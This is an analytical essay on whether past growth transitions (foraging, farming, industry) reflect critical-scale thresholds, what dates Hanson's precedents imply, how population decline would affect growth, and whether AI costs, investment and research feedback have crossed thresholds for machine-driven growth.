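Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that better statistics would help, because the early population estimates are largely guesswork. He found that Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. If he is right, the apparent step around 5000 BC in the table above may reflect one author's beliefs about farming rather than what happened.

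Garfinkel also examined several archaeological datasets, which he thinks economists had not analysed before. The most reliable ones were weak evidence against the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy. He found good evidence that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but almost none that this continued an older trend. A one-off change from slow to fast growth fits the data at least as well. He also thinks Kremer's model gives innovation too large a role in pre-industrial growth.

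The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended smooth acceleration in a reply to Garfinkel's essay, but he accepted that the population of AD 1 is too uncertain to show whether growth sped up in the following 1,500 years. Kremer's estimate of 170 million people in AD 1 implies that population growth rose from 0.037 per cent a year before that date to 0.061 per cent a year between then and 1500. If there were really 255 million people, growth instead fell from about 0.042 per cent to 0.034 per cent.

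Christiano replies that bad data should weaken both accounts. The belief that farming and industry were sudden revolutions comes from the same kind of guesswork, so it deserves no special trust. He argues that a smooth curve needs fewer assumptions, and that three separate steady growth rates fit the better data from after 1500 very badly. He also thinks the bursts of growth in radiocarbon records are what one would expect if growth accelerated smoothly but with a lot of noise.

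I find the point about simplicity less persuasive for farming than for industry. Foraging and farming obtain food in different ways, and farming could affect the total only once it produced a noticeable share. Christiano accepts that this could cause a sudden change in growth. He thinks people have offered so many explanations for a jump within the last 10,000 years that none is compelling.

### Did growth speed up while everyone was farming?

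If farming was a single regime, growth should have been roughly steady from when farming took over until industry began. Brad DeLong, whose estimates of world product Hanson used, thinks growth was not steady. His *Econ 210a :: Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor* (2026) gives the following rates of technological progress, which he calls guesses.

| Period | Growth in technology |
|---|---|
| Before 800 | under 3% a century |
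| 800–1600 | 8% a century |
| 1600–1775 | 20% a century |
| 1775–1875 | 80% a century |
| Since 1875 | 2% a year |

He measures technology growth as the growth rate of output per person plus half the population growth rate. While people remained near subsistence, most of this sum came from the population term.

The rise after 1600 is only weak evidence against regimes, because industry arrives so gradually in Hanson's blended fit that it overlaps with farming for centuries. The rise around 800 is stronger evidence, because a steady regime gives no reason to expect progress to become nearly three times as fast in the middle of the farming era.

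But the choice of dates makes that rise look larger. DeLong describes a dark age between 200 and 800, after the Roman and Han empires, so 800 is a low point, which lowers measured growth before it and raises measured growth after it. By Kremer's figures, population growth over the whole period from 200 to 1600 averaged 0.075 per cent a year, about the same as in the previous 4,000 years. DeLong also gives a different figure in *A Brief Note on the Near-Absence of Pre-1500 "Economic Growth"*, which puts progress before 1500 at about 5 per cent a century and does not divide it into periods.

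In his explanation for slow progress, scale matters but there is no critical size. Too few people had enough education, food and spare time to solve technical problems, and they could not easily share what they learned. But he also blames rulers who lived by taking what others produced and so encouraged ideas that helped them take more, a problem that more people would not have solved.

There may also have been thresholds within the farming era. In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, Shin and colleagues (2020) used the Seshat historical database to follow hundreds of states and smaller societies over thousands of years. These societies first grew mainly in size. Past a "scale threshold", they changed mostly in how they handled information and exchange, for example through writing and money. After they passed an "information threshold", they grew in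 size again.

This pattern supports the idea that some improvements come only after a society is large enough. But these thresholds concern how societies were organised, not how fast the world economy grew. The combined growth of societies that developed in this order could have been either steady or accelerating. The pattern is also not enough to show that size caused the later changes, since rulers may have copied writing and money from larger neighbours.

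### What would tell the two accounts apart?

The smooth and threshold accounts differ most clearly in the growth they predict between transitions. By Kremer's figures, world population grew about 60-fold between 4000 BC and 1500. If the growth rate rises in proportion to population, it should have increased about 60-fold over that time. If it rises with population to the power of 0.55, the exponent Roodman estimates for world product, it should have increased about ninefold. If farming was a steady regime, the growth rate should have stayed about the same. These predictions are so far apart that even rough data could distinguish them, provided that researchers estimated population at both ends of the period without assuming either account.

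China may offer the best chance to test this, because its rulers counted their people early. In Kremer's figures, its population grew by 0.02 per cent a year from AD 1 to 1000 and by 0.15 per cent a year from 1000 to 1600, which seems to favour acceleration. But much of the increase comes from the exceptional century after 1000, and starting in 1100 instead lowers the later rate to 0.08 per cent. A useful test would need long records from several regions, so that a single boom or war could not decide the result.

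Radiocarbon dates could help show whether growth changed abruptly at the transitions. If farming was a new regime, the growth rate in a region that adopted it should have jumped while the population was still close to its old size, then stayed high through several doublings. A burst that soon fades, or one that ends when the region reaches its new population limit, would fit smooth growth with random shocks just as well.

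Sudden losses of population would also help distinguish the accounts. Suppose a plague kills a third of the people who share ideas. In Kremer's simple model, technology should then improve about a third more slowly until the population recovers. On a threshold account, progress should barely slow in a society that stays far above the critical size, but should stop or reverse in one that falls below it. Researchers would have to measure inventions or skills directly rather than infer them from population growth, which is often fast after a plague because land is plentiful.

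Researchers would also have to decide which people to count as one population. Bouscasse and colleagues found that growth started late in England, despite its large population in 1300. If only English people mattered, that delay would be as hard to explain with smooth growth as with a threshold. A better comparison would use regions of similar size whose isolation we can date, as Kremer did, but with many more than five of them. If there is a threshold, regions just below it should have stayed on the old growth path indefinitely, whereas if growth is smooth, they should have made the same advances as slightly larger regions, only later.

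## What date do past thresholds imply for the next transition?

If farming and industry could each begin only once the old economy had reached a certain size, the next transition may also require the industrial economy to reach a certain size. Nobody knows what that size is, so Hanson estimates it by assuming that the industrial economy will grow by about the same factor as the foraging and farming economies did before something faster overtakes it. In the blended fit, which he prefers, the foraging economy grew about 480-fold and the farming economy about 190-fold. Turning those factors into a date also requires knowing how much the world economy has grown since industry began and how fast it is growing now.

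### How much has the industrial economy grown?

The economist Angus Maddison estimated that the world produced about $370 billion in 1700, $690 billion in 1820 and $37 trillion in 2000, all in 1990 dollars. Steady growth from 1700 to 1820 would put the figure for 1750 at about $480 billion, so world product grew about 77-fold between 1750 and 2000. Roodman finds that it doubled between 2000 and 2019. If it has grown by 3 per cent a year since then, it is now about 190 times as large as in 1750. At that rate it doubles every 23 years.

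On these figures, the industrial economy has only just grown by as many doublings as the farming economy did. Matching the foraging economy's growth would take another 1.3 doublings, or 20 years if the economy doubles every 15 years, as Hanson assumed in his sum of terms, and 30 years if it doubles every 23 years. The two precedents therefore imply a transition between now and the mid-2050s.

Hanson used DeLong's series, which makes a large allowance for new kinds of goods that ordinary statistics undervalue. The sum of terms he fitted to it rises about 320-fold between 1750 and 2000, roughly four times as much as Maddison's figures. The table extends both series to 2026 by the same method.

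| Series | Growth from 1750 to 2026 | Reaches 190-fold | Reaches 480-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maddison | about 190-fold | 2026 | 2046–2056 |
| Hanson's fit to DeLong | about 790-fold | about 1989 | about 2011 |

Maddison's figures probably give the fairer comparison. The factors for foraging and farming come mostly from counting people, so they leave out the gains from pottery, wine or writing. Adding the value of new goods only for the industrial era makes industry look further along than it is.

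### The dates Hanson worked out

Hanson calculated ten possible dates for the next transition in the May 2000 version of his paper. He used the growth of animal brains as a precedent, along with foraging and farming. Starting 550 million years ago, the largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, or about 16 times in all. He concedes that this is not obviously growth in world product.

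| Method | If industry matches the 58-year term | If it matches farming | If it matches foraging | If it matches brain growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of terms, growth in world product | 1963 | 2032 | 2066 | 2162 |
| Blended fit, growth in world product | none | 1976 | 1996 | 2072 |
| Blended fit, growth of the industrial term once it is the larger part | none | 2067 | 2075 | 2120 |

Three of the ten dates, 1963, 1976 and 1996, have passed without a transition. The 1963 miss matters little, because that date depends on the doubtful 58-year term. The other two misses are more serious, though both dates were already in the past when he published them. A new regime could start too small to notice, but one that grew as fast as he expects could not have stayed hidden since 1996. In his illustration, a regime that doubles every 2.3 weeks has almost no effect on world growth in 2040, but by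 2047 it has multiplied the economy by a larger factor than the previous two million years of growth did.

The date of 2066 appears to be a mistake. In the sum of terms, foraging went through only 1.2 more doublings than farming. At a 15-year doubling time, 1.2 doublings take 18 years, so the date should be about 2050.

The dates in the bottom row assume that the industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years from 2020 onwards, an acceleration that has not happened. At that rate, 7.6 doublings take 48 years. At 23 years per doubling, they would take 175 years, and the transition would come around 2195 instead of 2067.

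Hanson's best-known forecast has the same problem. In the essay copied in *Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2006), he expects a new regime within about seven doublings of the industrial economy, which he equates with seventy years. At the present pace, seven doublings would take about 160 years.

His forecasts also vary with the method. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he reasoned from the supply of and demand for investment and expected fast growth in about a century and a half. Four days later, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he reasoned from the sequence of regimes and said the change might come within 50 years or so. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he forecast it "within a century or so", and a reader objected that this is hardly a prediction because most people alive today would die before they could check it.

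In May 2000 Hanson found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century. He was less confident by December, when he wrote in the abstract of the revised paper that the evidence only "weakly suggests" that a new regime might appear in that time.

### Would the method have worked in the past?

Hanson checked his curves by refitting them to data only up to 1900. The sum of terms predicted that world product would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold growth in his series. The blended fit predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the transition to industry at about 2060, whereas the fit to the full data put it at 2020. Its estimate of the eventual industrial doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years compared with 6.3 from the full data. Hanson concluded that dates are less reliable than growth rates.

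This was an easy test, because industry was well under way by 1900 and the only unknown was when it would become the larger part of the economy. Someone forecasting the next transition today has to date a regime that does not yet appear in the data.

A harder test is to imagine a forecaster in 1730 who knows the whole history of foraging and farming but nothing about industry. The only precedent is foraging, which lasted 8.7 doublings in the sum of terms. Farming has been through 7.5 doublings and doubles every 860 years, so the forecaster would expect the next regime after another 1.2 doublings, or about a thousand years, around 2760.

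That forecast is wrong by a millennium, even though it overestimates the necessary size of the economy by a factor of only 2.3. The same 2.3-fold error today would shift the date by less than 30 years, because the economy now doubles much faster. The method therefore looks more precise than it did in 1730, but its estimate of the necessary size is no better.

### How much can two precedents tell us?

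Hanson treats the number of doublings in each regime as a random draw from the same distribution. If that distribution is a bell curve, the two precedents of 8.9 and 7.6 doublings give an even chance that industry will last between about 7.1 and 9.4 doublings. On Maddison's figures, it would reach those totals in about 2016 and 2068. The 95 per cent range is much wider, from no doublings to more than 22, because two precedents could easily be close together by luck. The upper end of that range is more than three centuries away.

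The precedents also depend on the data and end dates used. Deevey's population series gives only five doublings before farming, while Hanson's blended fit gives almost nine. If industry needed five doublings, it reached them in the early 1970s. The blended fit counts farming's growth up to 2020, when industry becomes the larger part of the economy. Stopping the count in 1750 would lower farming's growth factor from 190 to about 155.

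The implied date also depends on what we count. In the version of the scale argument that relies on luck, foraging lasted about 1.3 trillion person-years and farming about 0.9 trillion. People have lived roughly 0.7 trillion person-years since 1750. On current United Nations population projections, that total will pass 0.9 trillion around 2050 and 1.3 trillion around 2090. But if the chance of a breakthrough depends on output, measured in subsistence incomes, the industrial economy had passed both earlier totals by the early 1970s. Luck would also spread the likely outcomes over almost four and a half doublings, or about a century at the present pace.

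Comparing so many quantities across so few regimes is also likely to turn up some regularities by chance. *The Great Cycle Rule* lists several, including similar numbers of doublings, similar jumps in growth rate, and typical communities that grow from about thirty people to a thousand and then a million, and Hanson then adds another. Cold Takes reasonably treats his extrapolation as a best guess about what would happen if the pattern held, but sees no strong reason why it should.

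The date of the next transition would not show whether there had been a threshold. Roodman's smooth model gives a median date of 2047 for runaway growth, well within the range that Hanson's precedents imply, so a takeoff in the 2040s would fit both accounts.

### Would the pattern survive a different history?

Stuart Armstrong, who has studied AI predictions, proposes another test in *Non-causal models*. He imagines plausible changes to history and asks whether the forecast still works. The forecast is doubtful if either the trends behind it or the outcome could change without the other.

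He thinks Hanson's forecast fails because the timing of past transitions and the difficulty of starting the next one can vary independently. With better crops and more animals suitable for domestication, farming might have begun much earlier, or a Greek city might have industrialised. Either change would alter the past growth rates and dates without making it any easier to copy a human brain in a computer, which is one way the next regime might begin. Conversely, if humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been easier to preserve and scan, and brain emulations might have arrived in the 1960s or 1970s without any change to the history of foraging or farming.

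The first half of this criticism is weaker than it seems, because the old economies grew slowly. If the ice age had ended 20,000 years earlier and farming had begun then, the foraging economy would have been only about 6 per cent smaller at the transition. If Song China had industrialised around 1100, the farming economy would have grown about 115-fold instead of 190-fold. Using the smaller factor would shorten the forecast length of the industrial era by 0.7 doublings, or about 16 years at today's growth rate.

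The difficulty of the next technology has no obvious connection with how much earlier economies grew. A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that the real difference between forecasts based on Hanson's growth regimes and those based on Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, is the number of past cases, about four for the regimes and nearly 25 for Moore's law. More cases would help, but they would not explain why a new technology should become possible once the economy has grown by a particular multiple.

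A causal threshold could explain when a transition happens. Suppose we knew that industry needed a certain number of customers to cover its fixed costs. A different history might have changed when the economy reached that number, but the number would have stayed the same unless the costs changed. To forecast the next transition, we would work out what the next kind of growth needs and measure how close the economy is to having it.

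But that is a different calculation from Hanson's. In Chu and Xu's model, the industrial threshold depends on the fixed cost of industry, which has no effect on the farming threshold. Doubling that cost would delay industry even if nothing about foraging changed. So thresholds could exist even if the economy didn't grow by a similar factor each time, and similar factors wouldn't prove that thresholds exist.

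### What if population falls first?

A threshold is a size, so the date of the next transition depends on how fast the economy grows. Hanson's later post *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* puts the average doubling time at 20 years since 1961 and 24 years since 1980. Roodman describes a conventional outlook in which world growth settles at 2.5 per cent a year or less. At that rate, the 1.3 doublings still needed to match foraging would take at least 36 years instead of 30.

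A falling population may also shrink the economy before it reaches the threshold. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, the United Nations expects world population to rise from 8.3 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then start to fall. Women now have about 2.2 children each on average, down from four in the mid-1970s. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) suggests that population could peak much sooner, at 8.9 billion in 2053. On Maddison's figures, the economy would match foraging's growth at around that time. Matching the 16 doublings of animal brains instead would take almost two more centuries at today's pace, and both projected peaks would come long before then.

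Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what a shrinking population would do to growth. In his simplest model, as in Kremer's, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. Suppose population falls at a rate η, and income per person is growing at a rate g when the fall begins. Income then rises more and more slowly and levels off at

e^(g/η)

times its starting value. If both rates are 1 per cent a year, people eventually become 2.7 times as rich. If ideas also get harder to find, as Jones and his colleagues estimate that they do, people end up only 60 to 90 per cent richer. Meanwhile, their numbers keep falling towards zero.

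World product is income per person times population, so it must eventually fall as well. In the simplest model, if r = g/η is more than 1, the highest level world product reaches is

e^(r−1)/r

times its size when the decline begins. When r is 2, the economy grows by only 36 per cent before it shrinks. To gain another 1.3 doublings, it needs r to be at least 3, so an economy whose income per person was growing at 2 per cent a year could afford a population decline of no more than about 0.67 per cent. With ideas getting harder to find, r would have to be somewhere between 23 and 46 on Jones's estimates. Even a decline of a tenth of one per cent a year would then be too fast. An economy that had not nearly reached the threshold when population peaked would probably never reach it, unless population recovered or machines took over the work of the missing people.

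In this model, a shrinking population is a bigger problem than a small one. A constant population, even a small one, keeps adding ideas, so living standards rise without limit, though ever more slowly, and the economy can eventually reach any finite size.

Hanson reaches a similar conclusion about decline. Suppose an economy that has been doubling every D years suddenly starts halving every H years. All the output it will ever produce from then on equals what it would have produced in

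T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

more years of growth. He takes innovation to be proportional to output, so T also measures how much innovation is left. If women have 1.48 children each, population halves in about 60 years. With D at 23.9 years, T is about 43 years. Adding 30 years of growth before the peak gives about 73 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace. With 1.05 children each, the total is 58 years' worth, and with 1.68 it is 92.

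If each unit of output brings some chance of a new regime, this formula limits the number of chances left. The breakthrough might still come during the decline, but it is no longer certain to come eventually. The prospects are worse under a strict threshold, because output during the decline does not bring the economy any closer to the required size.

Hanson's figures are rough, since he assumes that growth switches to decline overnight and that output falls only as fast as population. He also says in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* that innovation "grinds to a halt", but a reader correctly pointed out that half as many people should still produce about half as many innovations each year. Growth still slows toward zero if the decline never ends, because each year's innovations are a smaller and smaller share of what people already know.

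The population decline may well end. Jones mentions communities with very high birth rates, such as ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, whose share of the population could grow. Governments could also pay people to have more children, although Jones told Stanford GSB that this works only if they start soon enough. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* notes that earlier slowdowns in growth each ended with a burst of innovation. But Hanson expects that even after births recover, innovation will regain its old pace only once the economy is back to its former size, which could take centuries.

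## What critical scale would machine-driven growth need, and has it been reached?

In machine-driven growth, machines would do most of the work, including making and improving machines, which could make up for a shrinking workforce. Extrapolating from foraging and farming predicts when this growth would start but doesn't explain why it would start then, as a real threshold must. Machines may still cost more than the workers they would replace. The world may be too poor to pay for the chip factories, power stations and experiments that better machines require. Or machines may contribute too little to their own improvement for growth to speed up by itself. Only the second obstacle, the cost of development, depends directly on the size of the economy.

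### When does a machine cost less than a worker?

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, describes an economy in which ordinary computers help people work, while intelligent machines can take their place. Nobody builds an intelligent machine until the wage it saves covers the yearly cost of owning it:

wage > P(i + d)

Here P is the machine's price, i is the interest rate and d is the rate at which such machines get cheaper. Owners must earn back the fall in price because they could have waited and paid less.

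Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds that AI chips deliver 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year, so the same computing power costs about a third less after a year. Suppose a machine that can do one person's job costs $100,000, its price falls at this rate, and interest is 5 per cent. Ignoring electricity and repairs, owning it for a year costs about $38,000, of which $5,000 is interest and $33,000 is lost value. Buying it now therefore makes sense only where the annual wage is above $38,000. A year later, the threshold is about $25,000. Wages growing at 2 per cent a year would take about 20 years to rise from $25,000 to $38,000.

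This threshold is therefore mainly technological. A larger economy is closer to it only if it is also richer per person, because doubling both workers and output leaves the wage unchanged. Scale matters more if making more computers makes them cheaper, which one version of Hanson's model allows for.

Once machines can do any job for less than the wage, growth changes a great deal. In the model it is

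g = (a + αh + γd) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth of general technology, h is the growth of the human workforce, and α, β and γ are the weights of human labour, ordinary capital and computers in production. Hanson sets a at 1 per cent, h at 1.5 per cent, and the weights at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02, and has computer prices halve every two years. The economy then grows by 4.3 per cent a year. If machines take over all human work, the 0.25 moves from α to γ and growth jumps to 45 per cent, a doubling every 18 months. Human workers increase by 1.5 per cent a year, but machine workers get cheaper by about a third, and investors can build as many as they want.

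In practice, machines would not take every job at once. Hanson also models a range of jobs, with computers taking over first where the human advantage is smallest. If that advantage were three times as large three-quarters of the way along the range as a quarter of the way along, machines could go from doing 25 per cent of jobs to 75 per cent in four years. This assumes that computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year.

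### Has completed work become cheaper?

Employers care about the price of a completed task, but AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text. A lower price per token saves nothing if the model uses enough extra tokens to offset it.

The evidence on AI prices conflicts. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the price of completing a task has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023. But *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds no clear fall in the price per completed task after adjusting for quality.

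Zhu matched 21,024 posted prices to a scale of ability based on test scores. For models of equal ability, the price per token fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Half of that fall came in two months, when new models arrived, and the price did not fall further from January to July 2026. Zhu then multiplied prices by the number of tokens each model needs to finish a fixed set of tasks. The resulting estimates are all too uncertain to show whether the price of completing the tasks rose or fell.

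These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Emberson and Roodman track the cheapest way to do a task, while Zhu's index covers all models on sale. If one company cuts its price from $10 to $1 and nine others still charge $10, the cheapest price falls by 90 per cent and the average by 9 per cent. The cheapest price matters more for replacing workers. Zhu's per-task figures also cover only 14 of the 87 models in Emberson and Roodman's data that were the cheapest for their capability, and they use token counts from mid-2026 for every earlier month. Zhu acknowledges that these figures cannot be used to test the thirteenfold estimate.

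The lowest price matters only for tasks that some model can already do. *The Price of Progress* notes that much recent progress has come from models that cost more to run. In an example from Epoch AI, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later if prices keep falling tenfold a year. At that rate, machines would become cheaper than workers a year or two after they can first do the work.

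Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the cost of models and people on the tasks the models completed. Even with a strict limit on the models' relative cost, the length of task that AI could handle doubled about every three months. This result may make AI look better than it is, because models may succeed mainly on the tasks that are cheap for them. Still, it suggests that the gains have not come simply from AI companies spending ever more relative to the cost of human work.

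There must also be enough machines. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers. The world has about a hundred times as many human workers, so growth would not have become explosive even if AI had been a perfect substitute for people. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take three years. The threshold here is the number of machines rather than the size of the economy that builds them.

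### How rich must the world be to develop the machines?

Developing better AI takes chips, power and years of experiments before anyone can sell the result. As with the railways and ports of early industry, the cost does not depend on how many people later benefit. A society can pay a fixed cost F if

F ≤ sY

where Y is its yearly output and s is the largest share it is willing to spend on the project. The critical size of the economy is therefore F/s.

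Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 per cent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 per cent before the boom. That is roughly $430 billion a year, largely from the biggest technology companies. The United States produces about a quarter of world GDP, so this investment is about 0.35 per cent of it. The table shows what the same amount would have meant in earlier economies, based on Maddison's figures.

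| Year | World product in 1990 dollars | The same investment as a share of world product |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | $2.0 trillion | 16% |
| 1950 | $5.3 trillion | 6% |
| 2026 | about $90 trillion | 0.35% |

If we adjust for price differences between countries, the American share of world product is nearer 15 per cent and the shares in the last column fall by about 40 per cent. Either way, the burden in 1900 would have been enormous, given that investment of every kind takes only about a quarter of world product today.

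This is a true threshold of scale, but its position is very uncertain. The world became rich enough to fund the 2026 programme in about 1997 if it was willing to spend 1 per cent of its output on such a project, or by the mid-1960s if it was willing to spend 3 per cent. Nobody could have bought these chips at either date, so affordability was not the last condition to be met.

Technology also lowers the cost of training a model much faster than the economy grows. By one estimate, better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year. Combined with cheaper chips, they cut the cost of training it by a factor of about 4.5 a year. After one year, an economy less than a quarter of the size could therefore pay for the same model, while the world economy takes about 46 years to quadruple at its present pace. So a year of technical progress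 helps an economy that is slightly too small far more than a year of growth does.

But the savings may depend on spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that OpenAI used only a tenth of its research and development computing power in 2024 for final training runs, and most of the rest for experiments. It also cites evidence that improvements in the main stage of training have raised efficiency 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. An economy that could afford only small models might therefore have found fewer of the improvements that make large ones cheap.

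Companies also keep trying to make their models more capable. Since 2020, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on computing in 2023. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, which implies growth of about fourfold a year. Three more years at that pace would raise its annual spending to about $2.6 trillion, or 2 per cent of today's world product.

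The size of the economy could therefore become a limit soon, though it has not been one so far. Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI developers could "run out of GDP", meaning that output would grow too slowly to pay for the next increase in computing power. In August 2026, Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Local opposition may become a limit sooner, since it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

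### When does growth feed on itself?

Cheap machines could raise growth without making it accelerate. Acceleration requires feedback, which automation can create in two places. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, distinguishes automating the production of goods from automating the creation of new ideas.

Consider machines that build machines. If each dollar's worth of machines produces m dollars of output a year, people reinvest a share s of that output, and a fraction w of the machines wears out, then the stock of machines grows at the rate

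sm − w

The capital stock expands only if sm is greater than w, where s is the share of output invested, m is the yearly output per dollar of capital, and w is the share of capital that wears out each year. In the world economy today, m is roughly 33 cents, s is about a quarter, and w is about 5 per cent. That gives growth of 3.3 per cent a year, close to the actual figure.

At present, m would fall if machines multiplied much faster than people, because there would be too few people to run them. Machines that needed no people would remove that limit. But self-reproduction alone would not raise growth above 3.3 per cent. Faster growth would require people to reinvest more or machines to produce more for their cost. Doubling either would raise growth to about 12 per cent.

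This condition does not depend on total size, so a small self-reproducing industry could grow as fast as a large one. Size matters only because the industry has to include every stage of production, from mines to chip factories. If the smallest workable chip factory is very expensive, the smallest workable self-reproducing industry must be large.

With research, growth can accelerate. Let A measure the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that A doubles when training a model of given ability takes half as much computing power. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in A makes models c per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent rise in capability adds e per cent to research effort. Research effort is then proportional to A^(ec). If yearly improvement in A is proportional to (research effort)^λ × A^φ, the growth rate of A is proportional to

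A^(φ + λec − 1)

Growth accelerates if the exponent is positive. Writing r for λ/(1 − φ), the long-run return to research, and taking φ to be below 1, the condition becomes

r × e × c > 1

In other words, each 1 per cent improvement must eventually lead to more than 1 per cent of further improvement. If it leads to less than that, the effects shrink with each round and the process fades. This is Kremer's model of people and ideas, with machines in place of people.

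Tom Davidson's 2021 review for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) argues that AI could restore the feedback between population and ideas, which broke around 1880 when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI systems could do research, extra output could pay for more of them, and growth could accelerate again. Models built to explain recent steady growth also tend to predict explosive growth once machines can replace people. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) surveys this literature.

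Davidson concludes that growth above 30 per cent a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is also plausible. In a survey he discusses, all the economists thought it 90 per cent likely that output per person would grow by an average of less than 5 per cent a year up to 2100. But the survey gave them only twentieth-century figures, did not mention advanced AI, and did not cover outcomes they considered less than 10 per cent likely.

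Hanson's version with learning by doing has a sharp feedback threshold. Technology improves with total past output, and computers get cheaper as the total number ever made rises. With his numbers, growth accelerates without limit once the weight of computers in production rises from 2 per cent to about 3 per cent, which means replacing only a twenty-fifth of human labour. The exact figure is unreliable because it depends heavily on how fast experience makes computers cheaper. Lowering the exponent for this effect from 0.89 to 0.8 moves the threshold to 5.4 per cent.

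### Is AI research past the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r, e and c for AI research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They take r to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They put c at 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. With these values, the condition is met if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

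The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, and its effect at the start may have been close to zero. That is a productivity gain of about 9 per cent per point. For a gain of 15 per cent per point, they would have had to become roughly ten times as productive.

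The staff probably overestimated the effect. In another survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be 2 to 4 per cent per point. Research also depends on more than people's own work, so doubling their productivity does not double research output.

But the 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain, because published estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely, and faster improvement implies a higher return to research. The table shows the threshold for several of those estimates, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

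| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Gain in research productivity needed for each index point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 18% |
| 3-fold (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, Anthropic's 9 per cent is already above the threshold. Research effort may have grown much faster than threefold recently, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that AI used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

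A second method of estimating e gives a more cautious answer. If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, e equals the share they spend on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number that measures the effect of better AI relative to that of more AI. Earlier studies imply that this number is between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, companies would have to spend over half their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would not be enough. These estimates rest on old models, though, and no company publishes the share it spends.

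Writing for METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. The evidence suggests that AI research was probably below the threshold in 2026, but not far enough below it for anyone to be confident.

The feedback seems to be getting stronger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from writing code themselves, to copying short pieces from chatbots, to using agents that can write entire files. In an Anthropic test cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the company's 2025 models made better research decisions than people half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows spending on coding agents for the median researcher rising from almost nothing in February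 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. This suggests that researchers find the agents useful, but it does not show how much the agents speed up research. In October, Epoch AI still answered "not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate AI research.

### Does a feedback threshold depend on scale?

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses a similar condition as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic:

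R = χa / σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements multiply when R is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. More money, computing power or researchers speed up the whole process but don't change R. A rich economy could therefore have rapid progress without feedback growth, and AI research could pass the threshold before anyone noticed progress speeding up.

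On this account, the threshold concerns returns rather than scale, but this assumes that χ is fixed. If promising ideas go unused because there are too few chips to test them, more chips would raise χ and therefore R. Burtsev accepts that χ may vary with the scale of research.

The relevant scale can also be the number of laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose each laboratory has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own and gains another 0.1 from each of the others. Four laboratories together have a reproduction number of exactly 1, and a fifth raises it above that threshold, although none could pass it alone. This resembles Kelly's model of towns, where contact between groups could matter more than the size of any one group.

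Passing the threshold need not lead to endless acceleration. If R is 1.5 and each new model takes six months to develop, the effect of an improvement cannot double faster than about once every ten months, however much companies spend. Progress may also get harder. In Burtsev's illustrative case, σ doubles by the time research is halfway to the limit of its current methods. If R starts at 1.5 and the gains from AI stay the same, R falls to 1 a third of the way to that limit. New methods could then raise R again.

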